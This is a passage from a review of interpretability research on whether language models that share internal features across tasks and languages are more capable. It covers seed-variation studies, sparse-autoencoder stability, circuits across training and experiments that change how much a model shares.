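But the researchers measured each model's overlap only on the tasks it passed, so the averages for the two models cover different tasks. For instance, only Qwen2.5-72B passed the task of multiplying and dividing three numbers written as words. That task closely resembles other arithmetic tasks, so including it probably raises the model's overlap within formal reasoning. Using only the 29 tasks that all six models passed would make the comparison fairer.

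### The comparison with GPT-2

Han and colleagues also applied their method to the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They dropped the rule that a model must be able to do a task, because GPT-2 would have failed most of the tasks. It got both prompts in a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. It did worse than guessing (25%) on the reasoning tasks because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts, although the right answers differed.

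In GPT-2, overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the six strong models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely distinguishable from chance. Leaving out any other domain did not weaken the pattern. GPT-2 therefore separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

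Han and colleagues conclude that the finer divisions appear only in a model that can do the tasks. They gave GPT-2 the same prompts, mainly to check that the divisions don't simply come from the prompts' wording. GPT-2 could represent many of the same words but did not show the same divisions.

It reveals much less about why one working model is better than another. A model that can't add has no working circuit for addition, so its most important addition neurons may mean very little. The method still selects the top 0.1% of neurons for every task, however low their scores. In GPT-2 that is about 37 neurons, against at least 1,311 in the strong models, so the overlaps are much noisier. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, several years older and not tuned to follow instructions. Any of these differences could have affected its internal organisation.

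A better comparison would use models that can all do the tasks but differ in how well they do them.

### More sharing or cleaner specialisation

The GPT-2 comparison measures specialisation, the ratio of task overlap within domains to overlap across them, rather than the amount of sharing. A model with overlaps of 12% within domains and 3% across them has the same ratio, 4, as a model with overlaps of 8% and 2%, even though the first model shares more in both cases. Among the six strong models, Qwen2.5-72B has the most overlap both within and across domains, but OLMo-2-32B is the most specialised, with a ratio of 5.9 compared with 4.1 for Qwen2.5-72B.

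A more capable model might share more features between related tasks while keeping unrelated tasks more separate. Han and colleagues suggest two reasons why separation could help. If two tasks use the same neurons, learning one may make the model worse at the other. A model may also need several kinds of reasoning at once, as when it predicts the end of a detective novel from the suspects' motives, the physical evidence and a chain of deductions. Separate neurons would help it avoid mixing these up.

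If separation does help, the strong claim is harder to defend, because the general factor depends on correlations between benchmarks in different domains, such as mathematics and history. Sharing within mathematics could explain why one mathematics score predicts another, but not why a mathematics score predicts a history score. If better models separated the domains more, sharing across domains would fall as capability rose. Soreq and colleagues interpreted their brain scans of people as showing a similar pattern.

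The six strong models show little sign of such a trade-off, since their overlap within domains is only weakly correlated with their overlap across domains (−0.21). Han and colleagues leave how this kind of organisation relates to performance to future work. Sharing across languages creates less conflict, because a question usually has the same answer in every language. That may be why the evidence that sharing rises with ability is more consistent for languages than for tasks.

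## Tests across training runs and repeated measurements

Differences in size and data could also explain why one finished model is more capable than another. Training the same model again with a new seed keeps size, data and design fixed. If the runs that share more features also score higher, that rules out scale, the main alternative explanation. Sharing might still not be the cause, since a lucky seed could improve several things at once.

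Sparse autoencoders and some other measuring tools have their own random seeds, so researchers also need to measure each model several times to separate differences between training runs from variation in the tool.

### Fifty runs of small models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of small open models, to give ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same collection of English text, about 300 billion tokens. Each run's random seed determined its starting parameters and how the training program shuffled the text into batches.

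Training runs of the same model size got similar scores. On the four tests where models of every size did better than guessing, the researchers looked for runs that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only two, both with 410 million parameters, and both had spikes in prediction error during training.

Similar scores did not mean similar answers. The researchers compared the answers of different runs using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

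κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agreed on 62.5%.

The group also trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from each model's activity. The results were similar across seeds, and larger models carried more of this information. These classifiers measure what a model represents, but they don't measure how many tasks use the same components.

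The group came closest to predicting scores from internals using statistics of the models' parameters, such as the spread of the weights. It sorted each run's checkpoints into five states and used the number of checkpoints in each state to predict the run's final score. At 410 million parameters the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.99), while at the four smaller sizes R² ranged from 0.03 to 0.75. But the five counts always add up to the same total, so only four can vary independently, and with ten runs, four random numbers would explain about 44% of the variance by chance on average. None of the smaller sizes did clearly better than that.

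The fit at 410 million parameters depends on the two failed runs. The parameters in those runs began to behave abnormally long before the scores fell, but a reliable prediction still required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A model's internals can therefore show that a run has gone wrong, but this result isn't evidence that they can be used to rank healthy runs.

### How little scores vary between seeds

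Training runs that go well differ so little that they leave almost nothing for shared features to explain. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a model with 300 million parameters, with a standard deviation of about 0.008 in loss, the prediction error that training minimises. A difference of that size changes the probability that the model typically gives to the right next token by about 0.8% in relative terms. Changing only the starting parameters or only the order of the text produced nearly as much variation as changing both.

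Benchmark averages can be just as steady. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose developers repeated the last tenth of training on three different sets of text. The three versions averaged 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6% on ten benchmarks, though their scores on one benchmark ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Complete reruns would probably differ more, since these versions shared the first nine tenths of their training.

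Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, can be much noisier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores varied between seeds about twice as much as the ±3.4 points the researchers expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions.

The choice of questions also adds noise to the ranking of runs. Suppose two equally good models take a test of 1,000 questions, and on 250 of them one model is right and the other wrong. Chance would typically separate their scores by about 1.6 points (√250/1,000). If the true differences between runs that differ only in their random seed are a few tenths of a point, the order of their scores is mostly noise, and by the attenuation formula any correlation with sharing will look much weaker than it is. Finding no correlation across these runs would therefore be poor evidence against the strong claim. Sharing could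 also matter for the far larger gaps between models with different training, even if it hardly varies between these runs.

The 50 Pythia runs could support a better test than anyone has reported. If researchers compared each run with the average for its size and pooled all 50, a correlation of about 0.29 would be statistically significant. They could also use loss instead of accuracy, because loss is less noisy when averaged over a very large number of predictions.

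Nobody is likely to run this test on leading models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes training large models repeatedly as too expensive and proposes estimating the noise in scores from the last few checkpoints of a single run. This helps judge whether a difference in scores is real, but the checkpoints all have the same seed, so they can't show whether runs that share more features do better.

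Training runs with equal scores may still handle unfamiliar problems differently, which may leave more for internal features to explain. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks that a model could solve perfectly with any of several rules. The models' attention patterns on familiar examples predicted which rule each would follow on new kinds of example. But ablation showed that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. So the weak claim can hold for an internal measure even when its causal effect is the opposite of what the correlation suggests.

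### When two models have the same component

To compare particular components across runs, researchers need to say what would make a component in one model the same as a component in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which they can correspond:

- function: they do the same job
- development: they appear at the same stage of training
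- position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth
- relation: they interact with other components in the same way
- configuration: they occupy similar regions in the space of the model's weights or activity

Trott thinks only the first is probably necessary. Two heads could do the same job in different layers.

Trott then examined the development and position of a simple kind of attention head, which attends mainly to the previous token. Such a head could help a model predict almost any text. Trott ran ten English stories through models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size, and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

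These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, whatever the seed. Their positions varied more, and in the smallest models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. When the strongest head's attention was tracked over training, its curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Correlations that high are easy to get, however, because any two curves that stay low until step 1,000 and then jump will correlate strongly.

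In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak. Stronger heads might be one reason larger models predict text better, but size could explain both the stronger heads and the better predictions. Trott identified the heads only by where they attend, and did not ablate them or compare their strength with the models' scores.

More specialised heads may also develop on a regular schedule. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. This ability and the heads that may support it developed similarly in Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

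### Following a model through training

Checkpoints show how a single model changes during training while its design stays fixed. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used them to follow the circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task, which Gupta's group also used, was to complete a sentence with the right name. At each checkpoint, Tigges's group looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

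The heads in these circuits changed even when the method of solving the task did not. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues found that the amount each step of the method contributed to the answer remained stable. A list of important heads can therefore go out of date within a single training run, and two models with different lists may still work in the same way.

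Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Only the highest correlation is significant, because there are only six Pythia models in that size range. But all the models except the smallest were about equally good at the tasks, so the extra components in the larger circuits evidently weren't needed to do the tasks well. Larger models have more heads and blocks, and may spread the same work over more of them.

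Sharing between languages also changes during training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied this change mainly in BLOOM-560M and found the same trends in the 7.1-billion-parameter version. They chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", and translated sentences with and without each concept into other languages. For each concept in each language, they found the 500 neurons whose activity best indicated that the concept was present.

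At first, different languages had mostly different neurons for a concept. By the end of training, any two languages shared about a sixth of their 500 neurons. This is about 9% on the overlap measure used for tasks (83 shared neurons out of 917 distinct ones).

The researchers also tested what these neurons do by setting the Spanish "earthquake" neurons to their typical level for sentences about earthquakes and having the model write with no other prompt. Manipulating neurons found from Spanish text mostly produced Spanish after 10,000 training steps, but mostly produced English on the same subjects after 400,000 steps. By then, the neurons influenced the topic independently of the language, though the experiment doesn't show that the model needs them to do any task well.

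Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that limited capacity forces a model to merge separate representations. This would explain why sharing grows as a model has more to learn. But if this were the only cause of sharing, larger models, which have more room, should share less, and the comparisons of finished models mostly found that they share more between languages.

### Features that change after scores level off

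Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured how much each feature matters to a task at different checkpoints. They used a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. Each feature has a single strength on a given piece of text but a separate direction for every checkpoint, so researchers can follow it through training without matching features from different dictionaries.

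The effect of a feature is how much the model's preference for the right word falls when the feature is removed, which the researchers estimated from gradients. They then compared its effects over time:

relative effect at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

If a feature's effect is 0.1 after 1 billion tokens, 0.3 after 4 billion and 0.6 after 286 billion, its relative effects, or shares of the total, are 10%, 30% and 60%. A feature with effects a hundred times smaller would have the same percentages, so Bayazit and colleagues concentrated on features with large effects.

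In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then levelled off, but the features behind it kept changing. Features that respond to particular word fragments became less important, and features for grammatical categories became more important. For one feature that responds to prepositions, 99% of its total effect across three checkpoints came at the last one.

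A similar experiment with a BLOOM model is more relevant to feature sharing. For each of six languages, the researchers listed the ten features that mattered most to subject-verb agreement. The lists shared clearly more features after 341 billion training tokens than after 55 billion, especially for languages in the Latin alphabet, although accuracy was similar at both points. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese had fallen slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens.

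Sharing can therefore rise without a matching gain on the task where researchers measured it. This is evidence against a tight link between sharing and performance, at least once a model does the task well. The evidence is modest because the sample had only ten features per language, and the extra sharing might have improved something the test didn't cover.

### Why rising together is weak evidence

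Over a whole training run, feature sharing and ability will often rise together because training changes both, much as scores on unrelated benchmarks can rise together with release date. Adding more checkpoints doesn't solve this, because the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run are snapshots of one developing model and are far from independent.

Some internal changes also follow the training schedule that developers set. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the speed at which representations changed roughly followed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters. The speed peaked at about step 2,000, when the learning rate stopped rising, and then declined. An internal measure that follows such a schedule could appear to track what the model is learning.

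The order of events is more informative. Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads that copy names appeared just before or while the model got better at completing sentences with the right name. This timing makes a causal role plausible, since heads that appeared afterwards could not have caused the improvement. But other components that nobody measured may have appeared at the same time.

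Comparing runs would be a stronger test, because if certain heads cause an ability, it should appear earlier in runs where those heads form earlier. But the timing hardly varies between seeds. Van der Wal's group notes this about its own runs and suggests that researchers may have to intervene in training to learn whether parameter changes are connected to the formation of circuits.

The smaller Pythia models allow another test, because their accuracy drops between 10,000 and 100,000 training steps. A measure that tracks ability should fall during that period, whereas one that merely grows with training would keep rising. Neither result would establish the cause, but a continued rise would show that the measure can increase while ability declines.

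### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were close to the average.

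The stable features were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones (0.44% of tokens versus 0.18%). Removing them also harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features more often responded to superficial details such as word fragments and punctuation.

The share of features that recur depends heavily on how researchers train the autoencoder. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders on a small Pythia model for each of three limits on how many features could be active at once. With a limit of 64, 64% of features were stable across all three seeds. With a limit of 128, 56% were stable, and with 256, only 3% were. Most features at the 256 limit were hardly ever active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

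More data also makes a difference. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B's activity with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. A feature passed only if it had its own partner in the reference autoencoder and the two closely matched in both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that rebuilds the activity. The table gives the percentage of features that passed for two types of autoencoder.

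| Tokens | Standard | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

By 25 million tokens, the smaller autoencoders already preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another autoencoder would find the same features. Bayazit's group checked that its crosscoders reconstructed activity consistently across three seeds, but the individual features could still have differed.

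Lim and colleagues also investigated which features recur. In about 82% of random pairs of a stable and an unstable feature, the stable one had closer neighbours in the dictionary. The researchers had expected isolated features to be the most stable, because an autoencoder would have few other ways to represent them.

A feature with close neighbours might pass the test by matching the wrong one, so the researchers checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. They usually were. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches seem to be correct. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded parts of the dictionary may represent important concepts that a model has to learn in every run.

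### When the most important features recur least

In some models, the features that matter most are the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In five of the ten models they studied, only 5–11% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of all features in the dictionary.

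They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions in the text and in a few of the numbers that make up a model's activity. Because of them, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. The autoencoder must reproduce that direction accurately, but can do so in many ways. Suppose the activity to reproduce is (10, 0, 0). One autoencoder might use

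5 × (1, 2, 0) + 5 × (1, −2, 0)

and another might use

5 × (1, 0, 2) + 5 × (1, 0, −2)

Both pairs reconstruct the signal exactly, but no feature in the first matches one in the second, since their cosine similarity is only 0.2. Removing the second feature from the first pair leaves (5, 10, 0), which has a large error in a direction where there was no activity. The feature therefore looks vital, even though it exists only because of how this autoencoder divided the signal.

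Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoders and restored it afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred, but recurrence across the whole dictionary hardly improved.

Sampling may explain why Delisle and Tan's results appear to conflict with Gerasimov's finding that stable features matter more, even though both groups studied GPT-2. The features that divide up the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so the random samples of unstable features that Gerasimov's group removed would have included few of them. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found that more important features recurred slightly more often.

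The problem is smaller in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance. In these models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features, respectively, recurred without any correction. Comparing the most important features of GPT-2 and Gemma could therefore show a large difference that comes mostly from the autoencoders.

Circuits can also vary with the sample of data used to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in five Pythia models using different samples of the same kind of data. The circuits worked about as well on another sample as on the one used to find them, with accuracy of 92.1% and 92.2% in the 160-million-parameter model, for example. Differences between the connections in two circuits may therefore reflect only the choice of examples.

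When researchers ablate random components as a control, the result can depend on which components they select. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated one such control with eight more random selections. The results varied little in an OLMo model, with a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points, but varied greatly in a Pythia model of similar size. The paper recommends at least five selections when the control has a large or unexpected effect.

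### Matching features or measuring how much is shared

A claim that two models share a feature needs more evidence than a claim that two dictionaries for one model do. Researchers can't compare the directions of features in different models, but they can check whether two features are active on the same text, as Lim's group did within one model. They still need ablation or a similar intervention to show that the features have the same function.

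Failing to find a match is even harder to interpret. If only 64% of features recur when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same model, two identical models would appear to share only about 64% of their features. Two different models that appear to share 50% might then be nearly alike. Researchers could estimate the highest overlap to expect by retraining the autoencoder on each model.

Researchers can test whether shared features explain capability without matching them between models. They can calculate how much each model shares features between its own tasks and compare the totals. If two autoencoders find different features in the same model, the proportion active on several tasks could still be about the same, just as two random samples of voters contain different people but give similar poll results.

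Gerasimov and colleagues give another reason to expect summary measures to be more stable. The unstable features they found rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied nearly the same region of the model's activity in every run. Different seeds seem to divide this region differently, as in the example with (10, 0, 0). A measure of how much the activity on two tasks falls within the same region would not depend on how the region is divided. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Michael Lan and others, which found that features span similar spaces even in different language models.

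Summary measures can still be wrong in the same way every time. A dominant direction that is active on every task could make all tasks look alike, and more so in some models than in others. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance in activity but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Measures based on neurons don't depend on the autoencoder's seed, but they still depend on the prompts and the attribution method.

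None of these studies retrained autoencoders on several models to see whether a measure of sharing between tasks ranks the models consistently. Doing so would take much less compute than training new models, and it would show how many repeated measurements are needed for a comparison with benchmark scores.

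## Experiments that change how much is shared

A direct test of the strong claim would change how much a model shares and see whether its scores change. Ablating a shared component in a finished model is not that test. The model has learned to rely on the component, but a model trained without it might have found another way to do the same tasks. Runs that differ only in seed don't settle the matter either, because their scores vary so little. Researchers need to train models that share different amounts but are otherwise alike:

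1. Train models of the same size on the same text, varying only something that affects sharing.
2. Measure sharing in the finished models to confirm that it changed.
3. Compare the models on a wide range of benchmarks.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with several seeds.

No experiment on sharing between tasks appears to include all four steps, but several come close to parts of it.

### Scale, sharing and scores

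Scale might raise capability partly by raising sharing. Statisticians call this *mediation*, and they describe it with two equations:

sharing = a × scale + other causes

score = b × sharing + c × scale + other causes

Here a is how much scale increases sharing, b is how much sharing improves scores when scale stays fixed, and c is how much scale improves scores in other ways. The total effect of scale on scores is ab + c.

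Suppose that a tenfold increase in parameters raises sharing by 4 points, that each point of sharing adds 0.5 to a model's score (b), and that the larger size adds 8 in other ways (c). The score then rises by 4 × 0.5 + 8, or 10, and sharing accounts for only 2 of that. Someone who compared only the large and small models would see the score rise by 10 and sharing by 4, and might credit each point of sharing with 2.5, five times its real effect. The comparison would look the same if sharing had no effect (b = 0) and size added all 10 points in other ways (c = 10).

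Evidence that larger models share more therefore bears on a, but the strong claim depends on b. Models of equal size can still differ in training data, so researchers have to set how much each model shares. They could also enlarge a model while preventing its sharing from rising. In the example, the score would then go up by 8 instead of 10.

### Dividing a vocabulary between languages

The nearest thing to such an experiment concerns languages and varies the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *Alignment without Transfer*, Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with about 1 billion parameters each. Some learned a single language, and others learned English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The researchers built tokenizers from text in 419, 20, five or two languages, each with a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens. With 419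 languages, each language gets few tokens of its own, so the tokenizer splits words into small fragments. The researchers call this tokenizer "starved" and the five-language one "fair".

For each fact that a model knew in both languages, they found the 100 neurons that mattered most in each. They then ablated the neurons found in one language and tested recall in the other:

carry-over = (d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

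The damage d is how much the log-probability of the right answer falls after ablating neurons found in the other language (cross) or in the tested language (own). The baseline b is the damage from ablating neurons found for a different fact. For example, if the cross damage is 5 with a baseline of 3, and the own damage is 8 with a baseline of 4, the carry-over is (5 − 3)/(8 − 4), or 0.5. The baseline matters a lot because ablating neurons for the wrong fact lowered the log-probability by 3 to 7 units, while ablating 100 random neurons lowered it by less than 0.02.

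Carry-over was higher with the two-language tokenizers than with the 419-language one. It rose from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic, from 0.34 to 0.56 for French, and from 0.51 to 0.61 for German. For German, the damage from the other language's neurons shrank, and the ratio rose only because the damage from German's own neurons shrank more.

A fairer tokenizer also makes a better model, which might by itself increase sharing. To control for this, Von Rad and colleagues compared checkpoints whose accuracy on the facts differed by at most one percentage point. The table shows the fair tokenizer's advantage over the starved one.

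| Language paired with English | Neuron overlap | Neuron overlap at equal accuracy | Carry-over at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.025 | +0.032 | +0.056 |
| French | +0.031 | +0.007 (not significant) | +0.054 |
| Arabic | +0.047 | +0.036 | +0.120 |
| Chinese | +0.001 (not significant) | +0.008 | −0.005 (not significant) |

Most of the effect remains for the three alphabetic languages, so the tokenizer does seem to change sharing itself. Sharing hardly changes for Chinese. The researchers suggest that a fairly small set of characters already covers most written Chinese, so extra vocabulary goes to multi-character tokens that add little. Each model had only one seed, so the significance tests don't cover differences between training runs.

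Matching on accuracy shows that better performance doesn't fully explain the extra sharing. It can't show whether extra sharing improves performance, because the researchers picked checkpoints that performed equally well. Their measure of transfer comes closer:

transfer = (monolingual loss − bilingual loss) / monolingual loss

Transfer is 1% if a model trained only on French has a loss of 1.00 and one trained on the same amount of French plus English has a loss of 0.99. Both models use the same tokenizer. The monolingual model gets whatever direct benefit the tokenizer brings but has no second language to share anything with. If sharing between languages helped, the bilingual models should have gained more from the fair tokenizer than the monolingual ones did.

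Transfer between English and the other four languages did not differ significantly across the four tokenizers in either direction. Average transfer from English into the other languages was −0.19% with the starved tokenizer and −0.68% with the fair one. Average transfer from those languages into English was −2.76% and −2.43%, respectively.

This is the "alignment without transfer" of the title, where alignment means similarity, measured as the share of sentences for which the model's activity is closest to its activity on the correct translation. The fair tokenizer raised alignment substantially in the early and middle layers, but transfer stayed about the same. Comparing languages alone would still have made sharing look like a good predictor of transfer, because German and French had both higher carry-over with English and higher transfer from English than Arabic and Chinese did. Sharing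 can therefore predict transfer across existing language pairs even if raising it deliberately doesn't improve transfer.

Similarity would also have predicted benchmark scores in this study, which is enough to support the weak claim. Switching from the starved to the fair tokenizer raised average benchmark accuracy by 5.2 points in German and 2.3 in English. But monolingual models also predicted text better with the fair tokenizer, even after training on equal amounts of text, and sharing between languages can't explain that improvement.

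Sharing could still help in other cases. All five languages have plenty of training text, so a model had little need to draw on one to learn another. Two languages also have to fit in the same parameters, which could cancel out a modest benefit from sharing. And the loss is measured on ordinary web text, where it depends only partly on recalling facts.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this one. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small bilingual models, pairing English with six other languages. They split text into tokens the same way throughout and changed only whether a token that occurs in both languages counted as the same token. In the middle layer they examined, shared vocabulary made the models' activity reflect similarities of meaning across languages much more strongly. They then trained each model further, in English only,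 to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When tested on this task in the six other languages, models with full overlap averaged 61.1% and models with none averaged 36.4%, where guessing gives about 33%.

The two studies measure different kinds of transfer. Kallini and colleagues tested whether a skill taught only in English works in another language, which could hardly happen unless the languages had something in common inside the model. Von Rad's group tested whether reading English helps a model predict another language. Holmström's transfer score, which was closely related to sharing in 21 models, measured the same kind of transfer as Kallini's study, so von Rad's tokenizer study doesn't overturn that result. Kallini's English scores are more relevant to general capability. They averaged 77.5% with full overlap and 77.1% with none, so sharing helped the skill carry over to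 another language but didn't make the models noticeably better at it.

### Models with specialised parts

The best-known intervention on sharing between tasks reduces it. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) took trained language models, made four copies of every layer, and trained the copies, called experts, to specialise in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one expert in each layer. The specialisation came from only 3,055 examples, in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to an expert. It mostly remained after the researchers trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples.

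The experiment compared these models with two controls trained on the same data. One was the ordinary model. The other had four experts and a router, but the experts were not trained to specialise. The table gives average scores on four reasoning benchmarks, calculated from the individual results.

| Starting model | Ordinary | Four experts, not specialised | Four specialised experts |
|---|---|---|---|
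| SmolLM2-135M | 12.2% | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% | 22.2% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.3% | 37.8% | 39.4% |

The specialised models mostly kept their reasoning performance, though the largest scored about two points below its ordinary counterpart. The experts also had different functions. Ablating the logic expert greatly lowered mathematics scores, while ablating the social expert slightly raised them.

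If a model's ability depended heavily on using the same components for different kinds of reasoning, separating those kinds of reasoning should have reduced its ability far more than it did. This is evidence against the simple idea that more sharing makes a model more capable, but it's hard to judge how strong, because AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't measure how much the ordinary models shared between tasks. Han's results suggest that ordinary models already keep kinds of reasoning fairly separate, in which case the intervention may have changed less than it appears to. The specialised models also still shared an important part, since ablating the language expert lowered scores on most of the benchmarks.

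A bigger limitation is that all four experts began as copies of a model that had already learned from all its text with one set of parameters, so each inherited anything that sharing had helped the original learn. The experts also gave the model roughly four times as many parameters in its layers, although each token still used about as many as before, and the extra capacity could have hidden a loss in performance from sharing less. The control without specialisation has the same capacity, but it learned from a mixture of all the data instead of in stages, so its lower scores with the Llama models could come from a worse router. Nobody has shown what happens when a large model has to use separate parameters for different tasks from the start of training.

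A much smaller experiment did intervene throughout training, and its results support some sharing. In *CORTEX*, Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) trained a model with 160 million parameters on six artificial tasks, such as reversing a sequence and adding numbers. Their method sorts groups of parameters into one shared part and six specialised ones. A group goes mostly to the shared part if the tasks push its parameters in similar directions. The model answered exactly right 97.6% of the time with a shared part and 95.6% without one, so the shared part removed almost half the errors. It also made the specialised parts more selective, in that ablating one did more damage to its own task relative to the others. Sharing and specialisation increased together, so a single scale from "separate" to "shared" can't represent the result.

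Two of the six tasks were combinations of others, such as looking up numbers and then adding them, so the test was unusually well suited to sharing. Removing the shared part also meant that each group of parameters learned mainly from one task's examples, so each group got less training as well as less sharing.

### When an intervention changes something else

No experiment of this kind can change how much is shared without also changing something else. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* is an unusually clear example. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. For a set of simple tasks, a sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

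When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, circuits shrank and predictions got worse. Smaller circuits may well overlap less, but the study measured their size, not their overlap. The models also had fewer nonzero weights, which is enough to explain the worse predictions without any reduction in sharing. When the researchers instead kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model larger, circuits also shrank, but predictions improved.

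Varying the strength of an intervention can help expose side effects. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five rules of arithmetic, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They trained 30 networks at each of several penalty strengths. In the deepest layer they profiled, a measure of specialisation rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.48 at strength 1 and 0.88 at strength 5, and was 0.87 at strength 10. The first layer remained largely shared.

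If accuracy kept changing between strengths 5 and 10, where specialisation plateaus, the penalty would have to be affecting accuracy in some way other than by changing specialisation. But Shi and colleagues mainly report how well the extracted parts of a network work relative to the whole network, which doesn't show whether the whole network got better or worse.

Several unrelated interventions would be a stronger check than one. A penalty on weights, a change of architecture and a change in the order of the training text would each have side effects, but probably not the same ones. If all three raised sharing and scores in the same proportion, in models of equal size, sharing would be the most likely reason for the higher scores.
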